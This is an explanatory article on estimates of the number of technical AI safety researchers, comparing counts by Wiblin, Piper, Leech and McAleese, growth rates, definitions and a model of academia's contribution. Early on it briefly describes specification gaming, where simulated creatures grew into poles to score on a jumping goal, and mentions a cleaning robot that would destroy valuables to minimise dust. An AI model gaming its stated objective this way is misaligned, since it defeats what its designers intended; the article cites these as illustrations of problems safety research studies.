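# How many technical AI safety researchers there are, and where they work

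## What is being counted, and the first estimates

Technical AI safety research is scientific work that aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend and to keep them from doing serious harm. It draws mostly on machine learning and mathematics. Researchers do it at AI companies, universities and nonprofits and, more recently, in government. Nobody keeps an official register of them, so since about 2017 a handful of people, most with ties to the field, have tried to estimate the number. Their totals run from about 50 in 2018 to about 600 in 2025, or a few thousand on a wider definition. The field grew in those years, but the estimators also disagreed about whom to include, and their numbers are hard to compare without knowing what each meant by "researcher", "full time" and "safety".

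### The work and the people who do it

Technical safety research includes work on specification gaming, a long-standing problem in which a system meets the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) gives an example. Programmers who wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump scored them on how far their feet rose off the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over. Researchers look for ways to state goals that a cleverer system could not exploit like this. They also work on transparency, which Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) describes as giving people more direct access to the goals and properties of systems that learn. Some of the research is conceptual and involves no experiments. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the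 Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) includes conceptual problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to train a model to report what it has worked out, even where a human checker would find some other answer more convincing.

McAleese uses "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts, and puts governance and policy research in a separate, non-technical total. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, a 2017 guide to the field published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin noted that around half the staff of a research organisation do other jobs, such as accounting, personnel management or running events. Counting everyone on a team page will therefore give roughly double the true number of researchers.

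Most estimators try to count full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one FTE. FTEs measure research capacity better than a headcount does, but estimators need to know how people divide their time, and outsiders usually have to guess.

Employers fall into five sectors:

- frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
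- other companies
- universities
- nonprofits, together with independent researchers, who often live on grants
- governments

The categories of employer are not clearly separated. Piper called OpenAI a nonprofit in 2018, but it now belongs with the frontier developers. Leech guessed that about a third of the dedicated safety community's work took place at universities, but he left that third out of his academic total to avoid counting it twice. Government hardly featured in the early years. None of the ten organisations that Wiblin named in 2017 as the most significant places to work was a government body.

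### Narrow and broad definitions

The totals depend most on what counts as safety. McAleese uses a narrow definition, counting only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He leaves out work on self-driving car safety and biased algorithms. A broad definition also includes making present systems robust to odd inputs, blocking their misuse, and the routine training developers give finished models to make them behave acceptably.

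Much work is hard to classify as safety or non-safety. Leech's example is robustness. If a little noise reliably breaks a system, that is both a safety problem and an ordinary engineering problem that any company would want to fix. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets, classified such work by intention. It covered projects whose members saw themselves as working on AI safety, or whom others in the field saw that way. It left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, so it could count one researcher and exclude another who did much the same work.

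The count depends heavily on the rule used. A hypothetical company might employ 10 researchers who work full time on alignment, the problem of getting an advanced system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Another 20 engineers each spend a quarter of their time on alignment, and 30 people work full time on filters that stop customers from misusing the company's models. Under the narrow definition, the company has 10 safety researchers if only full-time staff count, and 15 if part-time work counts as FTEs, because the engineers add 20 × ¼ = 5. The broad definition also includes the 30 people who build filters, which brings the total to 45 FTEs.

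The counting rule also changes each sector's share of the field. Suppose the only other employer is a nonprofit with 10 full-time alignment researchers. The company then has 50% of the field under the strictest rule, 60% in narrow FTEs and 82% under the broad definition. Companies with products to protect employ many people on misuse and routine safety training, so a broad definition will tend to raise their share.

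### Why people began to count

Most of the early estimates come from people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. They wanted the number for the argument, summarized in Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, that an extra person has the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. A neglected problem is one that few people work on, and an extra person is supposed to help more there because the first researchers make the easiest and most useful discoveries, leaving harder ones for those who follow.

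Wiblin applied this test to AI in 2017. He gave the problem 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. He wrote that the world would spend about $9 million that year on making advanced AI safe, compared with more than 100 times as much on speeding up its development and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. He also guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

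If effort is measured by the number of researchers and every later doubling achieves the same 1%, going from 100 researchers to 200 would achieve as much as going from 300 to 600. It would take a third of the recruits, so each recruit would achieve three times as much on average. McAleese's general rule is that the value of extra work is proportional to how neglected the area is. An estimate of the field's size that is three times too low would therefore make a career in AI safety look about three times as valuable as it is.

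Spending would have been easier to count than people, and AI Impacts did count it, but it is a poor measure of effort because pay differs so much between employers. The survey assumed that each researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year. If a lightly funded nonprofit researcher had moved to OpenAI, recorded spending on that person would have risen about tenfold, perhaps for the same research. Wiblin also thought that the field had too few researchers and more money than it could use.

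The argument has weak points. Returns may not fall steadily from the first recruit. Leech thought the field was short of senior people who could train juniors, and a newcomer to a tiny field with that shortage may get little done. He also argued that university work on neighbouring problems made AI safety less neglected than the headcounts implied. The people who quoted the low figures were often recruiting. That is no reason to think anyone distorted a number, but a recruiter could use either 50 or 150 to show that hardly anyone worked in the field, so there was little pressure to find out which was right.

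### The early figures and where they came from

The earliest staff numbers for particular teams are in the AI Impacts survey and describe the end of 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows. DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTEs, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. The company figures rest partly on anecdotes about hiring. The four groups together had about a dozen people. More than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme by then, but total spending was about $6.6 million, so most of the programmes must have been small.

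Wiblin's 2017 guide gives the first widely quoted total, fewer than 100 people in the world. He did not explain in the text how he reached it. The total includes people "directly working on the problem", and he recommended strategy research as well as technical research, so the number of technical researchers was probably well under 100.

Piper gave the next figure, writing that "it has been estimated" that about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, without naming the estimator. McAleese mistakenly dates this figure to 2020. A copy of the article that the blog TheWAY posted on 27 December 2018 already contains it, and the Vox address in the EA Handbook (2020), a reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the date 21 December 2018. The later date may have come from the Handbook, which linked to the article in November 2020. The wrong date makes the field appear to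 stagnate or even shrink between 2017 and 2020, but the two figures are rough guesses about 2017 and 2018 and are roughly consistent.

In 2020, Leech went through several lists while estimating what academics contribute. He found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on safety full time. A writer who signs as Larks covered about 110 AI researchers in a review of research published in 2019. Issa Rice's database, AI Watch, held 778 names, but many of those people were inactive or worked on other risks. The highest of these numbers is 21 times the lowest, though all of them are attempts to count the same narrowly defined community.

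For 2021, McAleese cites "this presentation" for a figure of fewer than 100 people working full time on technical alignment. The most likely source is the State of AI Report (2021), an annual slide deck by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. If so, McAleese left out a restriction, because the report's executive summary counts only full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs, and puts them at fewer than 50. A year later, in *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) gave the earlier number as under 100 and raised their estimate for large labs to 300. Two weeks before that, McAleese had estimated about 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two estimates are too close in time for growth to explain the gap, so they must differ either in what they count as safety or in which labs they cover.

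In a 2022 Twitter thread, which McAleese summarises, Todd argued that there were about 10 safety groups with about 10 researchers each, or 100 in all, up from about 30 in 2017. That would be growth of 27% a year, but both numbers are so round that the rate may not be reliable. Another guess from 2022, in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 150. McAleese cites the post in one line, without saying how its author arrived at that number.

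The guess of 100 to 200 is better documented. It comes from tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), where "EAs" are effective altruists. A footnote lists its inputs: 80,000 Hours' "fewer than 100" from 2017, the "around 50" from 2018, a survey of effective altruists in which 430 people reported working on AI, including governance, and a report that one online course in technical AI safety had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not work in the field. tlevin used his judgement to combine these into an order-of-magnitude estimate. He also illustrated why self-description is a bad basis for a count. At a conference in Boston, 89 of roughly 970 attendees had listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise, and the first five in alphabetical order were four undergraduates and a doctoral student.

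| Year described | Figure | Source | Whom it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | fewer than 100 | Wiblin | people working directly on the problem | not explained in the text |
| 2018 | around 50 | Piper | full-time technical researchers | an unnamed earlier estimate |
| 2020 | 37 | Leech | full-time researchers among Alignment Forum authors | personal knowledge |
| 2021 | fewer than 50 | State of AI Report | full-time safety researchers at major labs | not explained in the summary |
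| 2021 | fewer than 100 | a presentation that McAleese cites | full-time technical researchers | unknown |
| 2022 | about 100 | Todd, through McAleese | researchers in safety groups | 10 groups of 10 |
| 2022 | about 150 | a LessWrong post that McAleese cites | full-time technical researchers | unknown |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | tlevin | full-time technical researchers | a blend of earlier figures |

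The fairly close agreement among the three guesses for 2022 is weak evidence, because tlevin built on the figures from 2017 and 2018, Todd multiplied two round numbers, and the people making these guesses read the same few websites. The early figures support an order-of-magnitude estimate of tens of technical researchers in 2017 and 2018 and the low hundreds by the middle of 2022, all on a narrow definition. None of the worldwide totals came with a breakdown by employer, so finding out how many of those 100 or 200 people worked at a company, a university or a nonprofit would have required listing the organisations and counting their researchers.

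## Counting organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese improved on the round guesses of 2022 by listing every organisation he could find that did AI safety research, estimating how many researchers each one had and adding up the estimates. He calls this an organisational estimate. He first did it in September 2022, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and got 277 technical researchers. Three years later he repeated the exercise and got about 600. Both posts include the full table of organisations, which quite a few readers used to check the sums and dispute individual rows.

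### How the method works

In 2022 McAleese counted researchers using four kinds of evidence, which he ranked by reliability. The most reliable was an organisation's own web page listing its researchers, followed by asking people who worked there, then counting people who had written publications or forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee figures. He set out to measure full-time equivalents, but team pages rarely show how people divide their time, so his method counts full-time staff and misses most people who combine safety work with other work.

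The large companies were harder to count. For DeepMind, McAleese counted the different authors of publications with a safety tag. For OpenAI, he used code that he later shared as *AI safety scraping scripts*. The code collects the company's papers and their authors, but someone has to mark each paper as safety-related or not and fill in missing names by hand. Counting authors includes people who helped with only one safety paper and omits engineers who are never named on one. McAleese estimated that each company had 20 researchers, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 60 at DeepMind and from 5 to 50 at OpenAI.

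The second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), covers more organisations but has less documentation. McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organisations, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also gave him data. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" in a reply to a reader. The 2025 table omits the range and confidence rating that the 2022 table gives for every row, so readers cannot tell which numbers he trusted.

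### The 2022 count

The 2022 table has 21 named groups and a row called "other". The largest named group was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, with 25 researchers. DeepMind and OpenAI followed with 20 each, Anthropic with 15 and the nonprofit Redwood Research with 12. The remaining groups had 10 or fewer. McAleese had high confidence in 12 rows, but these were mostly small groups with good team pages, and together they account for only 86 of the 277 researchers. Anthropic's was the only estimate in which he had low confidence.

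McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for the total by adding up the lower ends of all the rows, and then the upper ends. That is much too wide if the errors in different rows are independent, because an overestimate at one organisation will often cancel an underestimate at another. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. But they are probably not fully independent. If he defined "safety" too narrowly, he did so in every row, and the range should be wider than 200 to 375. Neither range allows for organisations he didn't know about.

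The "other" row has 80 people, or 29% of the total, and is the least reliable part of the count. It began as a row for authors on the Alignment Forum. Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that most of these authors were not independent. He looked at eight prominent ones, and four or five already worked for an organisation in the table or for a programme that McAleese might count separately. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about the previous six months and kept those who did not belong to another row. The 80 who remained included independent researchers, people on training programmes, and master's and doctoral students.

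This fixed the double counting, but it didn't establish that the 80 worked on safety full time. Elsewhere in the post, McAleese fitted a curve to the number of posts per author, which gave about 80 people posting once in six months, 16 posting twice and 6 posting three times. Someone who posts once in six months may be a full-time researcher who publishes elsewhere, or a student interested in the subject. McAleese's range for the row was 15 to 150.

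Other corrections in 2022 mostly lowered the estimates. McAleese cut the estimate for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 15 to 10 and the one for the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 30 to 25. Zach Stein-Perlman noted that many people on the Center's website did not do safety research, though he was sure more than 5 did. The non-technical table attracted more objections. A commenter named Mauricio argued that several policy institutes on the list had only a few staff who worked on AI safety, and that the non-technical total should be about 55 instead of 93. McAleese accepted some of his points and settled on 86, with a range of 41 to 203.

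He rounded the two totals to 300 technical researchers, up from 277, and 100 non-technical researchers. In his conclusion, he gave a more conservative order-of-magnitude estimate of around 100 for the whole field.

### The 2025 count

The corrected 2025 post lists 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at organisations that were still active. An earlier version had 645 and 620. The difference comes mostly from Apart Research, which runs hackathons and other short research projects. The earlier table listed it twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader asked about this, McAleese acknowledged the mistake and replaced both rows with one of 30. The corrected table still has the old total of 645 at the bottom, but its rows add up to 629, or 604 without the three closed groups, so 604 is the better figure to use. The number of organisations is also inconsistent, with 70 in the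 text, 67 of them active, and 69 in the table, 66 of them active.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has the most technical FTEs, with 50. Anthropic has 40. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each. Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has 29. These six account for 35% of the total. Of the 66 active groups, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and together those 38 have 128.

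McAleese also gave each organisation a single research category. In his table, evaluations, the testing of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, has 100 FTEs at three organisations, more than the 82 working on the safety of large language models at active organisations. He nevertheless names general technical safety research, language-model safety and interpretability as the largest categories by both number of organisations and FTEs. The categories are crude, since all 40 of Anthropic's researchers appear under interpretability and all 15 of OpenAI's under language-model safety.

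Matching the rows of the two tables shows where the extra researchers came from.

| Group of employers | FTEs in the 2022 count | FTEs in the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 groups named in 2022 | 197 | 223 |
| Groups that existed by 2022 but had no row then | no rows | 143 |
| Groups that started in 2023 or later | no rows | 238 |
| "Other" | 80 | no row |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 21 groups that McAleese listed in 2022 grew only slightly by 2025, from 197 researchers to 223. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but the other 19 shrank from 178 to 153. Three of those 19 had stopped doing technical research by 2025, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McAleese now lists as an advocacy group. Some of the changes seem to be revised estimates rather than changes in staff. McAleese's figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from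 25 to 10, and a member of its staff told McAleese that 10 was far too low.

Most of the increase came from new organisations, but a large part came from groups that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had not listed then. By his founding dates, there were 20 of these, with 143 FTEs in 2025. Some of their members were probably counted in the 2022 table's "other" row, which included people from the MATS programme. The 2025 table has no such row, and the only people it lists without an organisation are two who work under their own names. Subtracting the 2022 total of 277 from the 2025 total of 604 therefore compares a short list of organisations plus 80 individuals with a longer list plus two individuals.

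McAleese also used a looser definition in 2025. His 2022 count included only work meant to reduce existential risk. When a reader asked whether the 2025 count was limited to misalignment, he replied that it also covered misuse, and that most of the people in it worked on subjects such as aligning language models, robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The effect on the total may be small, since the five groups in his AI security category, for instance, have only 21 FTEs.

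McAleese put non-technical work at 500 FTEs in 49 organisations, although the printed table still shows an earlier count of 489 in 45. This total is less reliable than the technical one and may well be too high. A commenter named Sean, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, wrote under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI. He expected the same problem at other institutes with a broad remit. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated the FTEs at some of them.

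### How fast the field has grown

Going from 300 technical researchers to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year. McAleese's models gave 28% in 2022 and 21% in 2025. The two models rest on opposite assumptions about the past, so the lower figure in 2025 doesn't show that growth has slowed.

McAleese had no records of how many researchers each organisation employed in earlier years, so he relied on assumptions. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero in the year it started to its size at the time. An exponential curve fitted to the resulting yearly totals since 2000 rose by 28% a year. In 2025 he assumed instead that each organisation had always had the same number of researchers as it did then. A group that started in 2015 and had 10 researchers in 2025 would have had 5 in 2020 under the first assumption and 10 under the second.

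The constant-size rule inflates the early years. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the 2025 table and started in 2010, so the model gives it 30 in 2010. A commenter named Daniel, who was around the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people in the world had then worked on what he would call existential risk from AI. The rows add up to 56 for that year. McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high and explained that the constant-size rule was the cause. For 2016, the rows add up to 108 FTEs, including 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, whereas the AI Impacts survey had found 3 or 4 at DeepMind and about one at OpenAI.

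Counting too many researchers at the start makes the estimated growth rate too low. The constant-size rule also ignores growth within existing organisations, so the 2025 curve rises only when a new organisation opens and doesn't reflect Anthropic's increase from 15 to 40.

The choice of rule matters a lot over the three years between the counts. The last two rows of this table show the 2025 list counted under each rule.

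| What is compared | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| His exact totals | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Named organisations only, without "other" | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| 2025 list, each group always at its present size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2025 list, each group growing in a straight line from zero | about 130 | 604 | about 66% |

Neither rule matches McAleese's 2022 counts well. The straight-line rule gives Redwood Research 2 or 3 researchers that year, when he had counted 12, and gives none to groups that had just started, although three of them already had 10 each. The constant-size rule gives Anthropic 40, when he had counted 15. Growth must be somewhere between 16% and 66%, and the best available estimate is probably the 26 to 30% from comparing the two totals directly. The longer list in 2025 inflates that estimate, while the missing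 "other" row lowers it.

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which he reports is about 20% below what he calls the true value of 604. Most of the shortfall comes from the starting point. The model used an older version of the table that adds up to 237 researchers, and a prediction of 484 at 28% growth a year implies a start of about 230. Starting from the published total of 277, the same growth rate gives 581. This closer match is still weak evidence that the model was right, because 604 is also McAleese's estimate, based on a longer list and a looser definition.

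The 2022 post has two forecasts for when the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers, 2028 in its model and 2030 in its conclusion. Reaching 1,000 by 2030 from the starting count of 300 requires growth of only 16% a year. Reaching it by 2028 from the 2025 count of 604 would take 18% a year. The forecast for organisations was much less accurate. McAleese expected the number to double from 20 to 40 by 2029, and his 2025 list already had 66 active ones, though he had overlooked some of these in 2022.

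One reader thought that the 2025 curves were starting to level off. McAleese replied that the year was not over and that he had not yet seen all the organisations that would start in it. That explains only part of the pattern, because the drop begins before 2025. In the table, organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs, those founded in 2024 have 83 and those founded in 2025 have 24. The number of new organisations rose from 10 in 2023 to 15 in 2024, but the newer ones are smaller. Young groups have had less time to hire, and their websites are harder to find. Because the model holds older groups at a fixed size, it will tend to show a slowdown in the latest years whether or not one is happening.

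### Safety staff and capabilities staff

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* concluded that the number of staff in capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, was growing at roughly 30 to 40% a year, faster than the 21% growth rate for safety. If so, safety researchers would be a shrinking share of the people who work on advanced AI, even as their number doubled.

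The commenter took the evidence from Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), an essay on how soon AI might match people at most tasks. According to Todd, OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had each more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. That is growth of about 78% a year for OpenAI, at least 32% for each of the other two companies and 41% for papers. The range of 30 to 40% fits the lower figures but not OpenAI's.

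Company headcounts are a poor measure of capabilities research. Todd acknowledged that it was hard to separate the people who advance capabilities from those who sell the product or do other machine learning work, and OpenAI's staff in 2025 included many people in sales, support and administration. Later figures have the same weakness. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts one leading company at about 6,700 employees, growing 40% a year. The paper's projections, which the writer admits are reckless, have OpenAI's total staff doubling every year between 2027 and 2030.

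The 21% growth figure for safety research is no more reliable than the commenter's estimate for capabilities, because the rule behind it makes growth look too slow. The two totals give 26 to 30%, which is only a little below that estimate, and the difference is well within the error of either number. OpenAI's total staff clearly grew faster than the worldwide safety count, but it is uncertain whether the number of capabilities researchers across all companies and universities did too.

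### Whether the count is too low

Several readers thought 604 was too low. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30. McAleese replied that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications and had counted teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that the companies had grown quickly and that he could be underestimating them. He also conceded that many staff might work on safety some of the time, which could add many full-time equivalents.

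Others pointed to missing organisations. One reader thought there were dozens that did at least some safety work. McAleese said he had never come across the ones this reader named and would add them. A commenter named Ben, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety organisations. The table has one Chinese row, for Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Ben also estimated that his centre had 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10.

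One reader objected to the count after comparing the two posts year by year. McAleese's 2022 post estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 post estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years, and that if this continued, the true number was probably 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model.

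The change of model explains the whole revision for 2016. Under the straight-line rule, the 2025 table gives about 26 researchers for that year, and the table behind the 2022 model gives about 25. So the reader's example isn't evidence of an undercount. The 143 FTEs at groups that McAleese overlooked in 2022 are better evidence, though those groups were probably smaller at the time and some of their people were in the "other" row. He is probably still missing people, but the two posts don't show how many.

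A rough calculation shows what an undercount of 50% would require. If McAleese missed three dozen small groups of the usual size, about 3.4 FTEs each, that adds about 120. Doubling his figures for the four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) adds 90. Restoring an "other" row of 80 and correcting Ben's centre to 18 brings the total to about 900. All of these errors would have to be present at once, and no overcounts could offset them.

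The 2025 table probably overcounts in some places. It lists a total of 78 FTEs at MATS, Apart Research, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses several safety groups. These organisations train or host researchers, some of whom may also be counted in other rows. Ben added that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, although he expected the people left out to outnumber those wrongly included. Readers may also be more likely to write in when their own group looks too small than when it looks too large.

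McAleese does not appear to have published an update in 2026, but a larger count is under way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the several weeks a contractor spent that spring trying to find every AI safety organisation in the world for MATS and estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. The project covered policy and training as well as research, and relied almost entirely on public information. The notes show how hard it is to reach a total and do not give one, but the contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year.

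Adding up team pages would count Nick Fitz four times, because he appeared in a senior position at four organisations. This happens because people who fund new groups often end up advising or helping to lead them. Contractors can be missed entirely, and the notes' author remarks that nobody in the field had counted him or her. Many websites turned out to be left over from short-lived projects, with a statement about the importance of the problem, a contact address and no sign of activity. Some organisations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in several fields, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, and it is unclear whether a count should include a fifth of its staff or none of them.

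Safety researchers can't be counted from public output at an organisation that publishes no research. Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees, but its only public presence seemed to be a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. McAleese's 2025 table does not include it. The company would tie for the largest entry in the table if all 50 were safety researchers, but it might not belong there if they were mostly building a more capable model.

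Ben's main criticism was that McAleese's figure of 604 covers only people at AI safety organisations, while a good deal of safety research takes place at organisations that don't use the label. He could vouch for this at universities, where he worked and where some researchers focus almost entirely on safety without calling it that or belonging to a safety group. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field. He gave the example of a researcher who thinks of their subject as language models and divides their time between ordinary benchmark tests and new alignment methods, and who is left out of his count.

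## Estimating the academics whose work bears on safety

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate part of what McAleese's 2025 count leaves out. He started with every academic who worked on AI, rather than a list of safety organisations, and estimated how much of their work would help make very advanced systems safe. He concluded that the contribution of academics outside the dedicated safety community was at least of the same order of magnitude as that of the people inside it. He was highly confident that the academics' contribution was notable, but had little confidence in his specific numbers. He declared a conflict of interest because he was a doctoral student at the time.

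### Why work with other aims might count

Leech wrote about adjacent academic work, meaning university research that has another aim but may still help reduce the dangers of advanced AI. In the comments under his post, he passed on an example from Ben Garfinkel. A robot trained only to minimise dust might throw out dusty valuables, or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want this robot, so a company that hopes to sell cleaning robots must first find a better way to give them goals. People who worry about much more powerful systems are trying to solve the same problem.

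Research on transparency also overlaps with safety. Leech noted that 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary by Evan Hubinger relied on transparency, which was already very fashionable in universities.

These examples support what Leech calls the weak form of the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will carry over to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). A still weaker form also counts indirect help, such as convincing sceptics that there is a problem. Leech found a list of specification-gaming examples useful for this when talking to specialists. But he acknowledged that short-term and long-term safety might be separate classes of problem, with progress on one barely helping the other. In that case, the relevant share of academic work would be near zero.

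### The model

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then used four percentages to filter their work:

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. It is a separate quantity and does not mean C times S.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

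The safety-relevant share of academic AI work, SR, is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term counts the part of capabilities work that makes present systems safer and will still help with advanced ones. The second counts the part of short-term safety work that will also help with advanced systems. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the adjacent field. The result measures an amount of work, like a total in FTEs, rather than a headcount.

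Leech then applied a discount of 80%, counting a unit of adjacent work as a fifth of a unit of work aimed directly at AGI. He accepted some of the usual complaints about academia, including its paperwork and the pressure to publish quickly and conform. Because he wanted a lower bound, he chose a discount he considered very high and gave academia no credit for its senior researchers, its influence on policy and students, or its access to government funding. He also left out industry and every academic field other than computer science. Even so, his interval for the academic contribution was very wide, and he warned readers not to trust the model's averages. 80,000 Hours later adapted the model for one of the three estimates it combined into a total.

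### A worked example

The values in this example are purely illustrative and are not Leech's. Suppose that there are 90,000 academics, that 90% of AI work goes into capabilities and 2% into short-term safety, that 5% of capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work overlaps with long-term safety. Then

SR = (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0045 + 0.0020 = 0.0065

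The share of academic AI work relevant to safety is 0.65%, equivalent to the output of 585 academics. After the 80% discount, that is equivalent to the work of 117 dedicated safety researchers.

If only 1% of short-term safety work carries over to advanced systems, instead of 10%, the estimate falls by a factor of ten, to about 12 researchers, because this share (SL) multiplies both terms of the formula. The other inputs matter less, apart from the discount.

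| Change to the example | Relevant work, in academics | Value after the discount, in dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 117 |
| SL is 1% instead of 10% | 59 | 12 |
| CS is 0.5% instead of 5% | 221 | 44 |
| 84,000 academics | 546 | 109 |
| 103,000 academics | 670 | 134 |
| Discount of 98% instead of 80% | 585 | 12 |

The number of academics is the only input that anyone could look up, and varying it across Leech's whole range changes the answer by less than a quarter. The answer depends mostly on SL and the discount, which are judgements about how AI will develop and what will turn out to be useful.

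The model can also be run backwards, which avoids having to choose the four percentages. Leech knew of 37 full-time safety researchers among the 94 Alignment Forum authors. With an 80% discount, matching them would take 185 academics' worth of relevant work, or about 0.2% of the academic total. Using the roughly 110 researchers in Larks's review of 2019 instead raises the figure to about 0.6%. So anyone who accepts the discount and thinks that at least about 0.6% of academic AI research will help with advanced systems should agree with Leech's conclusion.

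Leech guessed that a third of the dedicated community's work took place at universities. If the same share applied to the 37 full-time authors, about 12 of them would have worked there. This estimate applies a guess about work to a count of people, but it is one of the few early indications of how the field was divided among sectors.

### What critics thought the work was worth

The people who commented on Leech's post mostly disputed how much academia's work was worth, and few disputed that academia was large. A commenter named Buck put the chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions at around 30%, and thought it more likely that adjacent work should be discounted more heavily. Buck believed that alignment probably requires "really focused attention", and that people who are trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of its core problems. Buck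 suggested estimating what academia and the dedicated field had each achieved and calculating the discount from that, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work when weighted by value.

On Buck's figure, the dedicated field produces 70% of the value and everyone else produces 30%, or three sevenths as much. With 37 full-time researchers in the dedicated field, the outside contribution is equivalent to about 16 more. To match that, the 585 academics' worth of relevant work in the worked example would have to be discounted by about 97% instead of 80%. People outside the dedicated field would still produce 30% of the value, which most lists of safety organisations would miss.

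In a quick check of the academic record, Leech found nine contributions from roughly two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour, and adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples designed to fool it. The dedicated community had produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019, and he thought two of them were more significant than anything on his academic list. Buck pointed out that this fitted badly with Leech's claim about relative productivity. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had happened across, and that there were probably many more if even he could think of nine. Neither had a systematic review, so the check isn't enough to determine the size of the discount.

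Other commenters gave reasons why the discount might be large:

- Vojta, who thought motivation might matter most, was very unsure how much less useful research becomes when its author doesn't know about the risk. The loss could be 10%, but Vojta wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%.
- One commenter argued that general progress in a field has diminishing returns for any particular hard problem that the field doesn't focus on, so the discount should grow over time.
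- Another thought that almost all dedicated safety work helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research is neutral or does the opposite. The formula has no term for harm, so it can't allow for this.
- A later commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, thought that at least 90% of research on explaining models' decisions had very little value for understanding how the models actually work.

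The radiology commenter's views don't fully support either side. In the same comment, they argued that companies had enormous commercial reasons to make their models robust, and that Leech had missed a good deal of safety work by looking only at academia.

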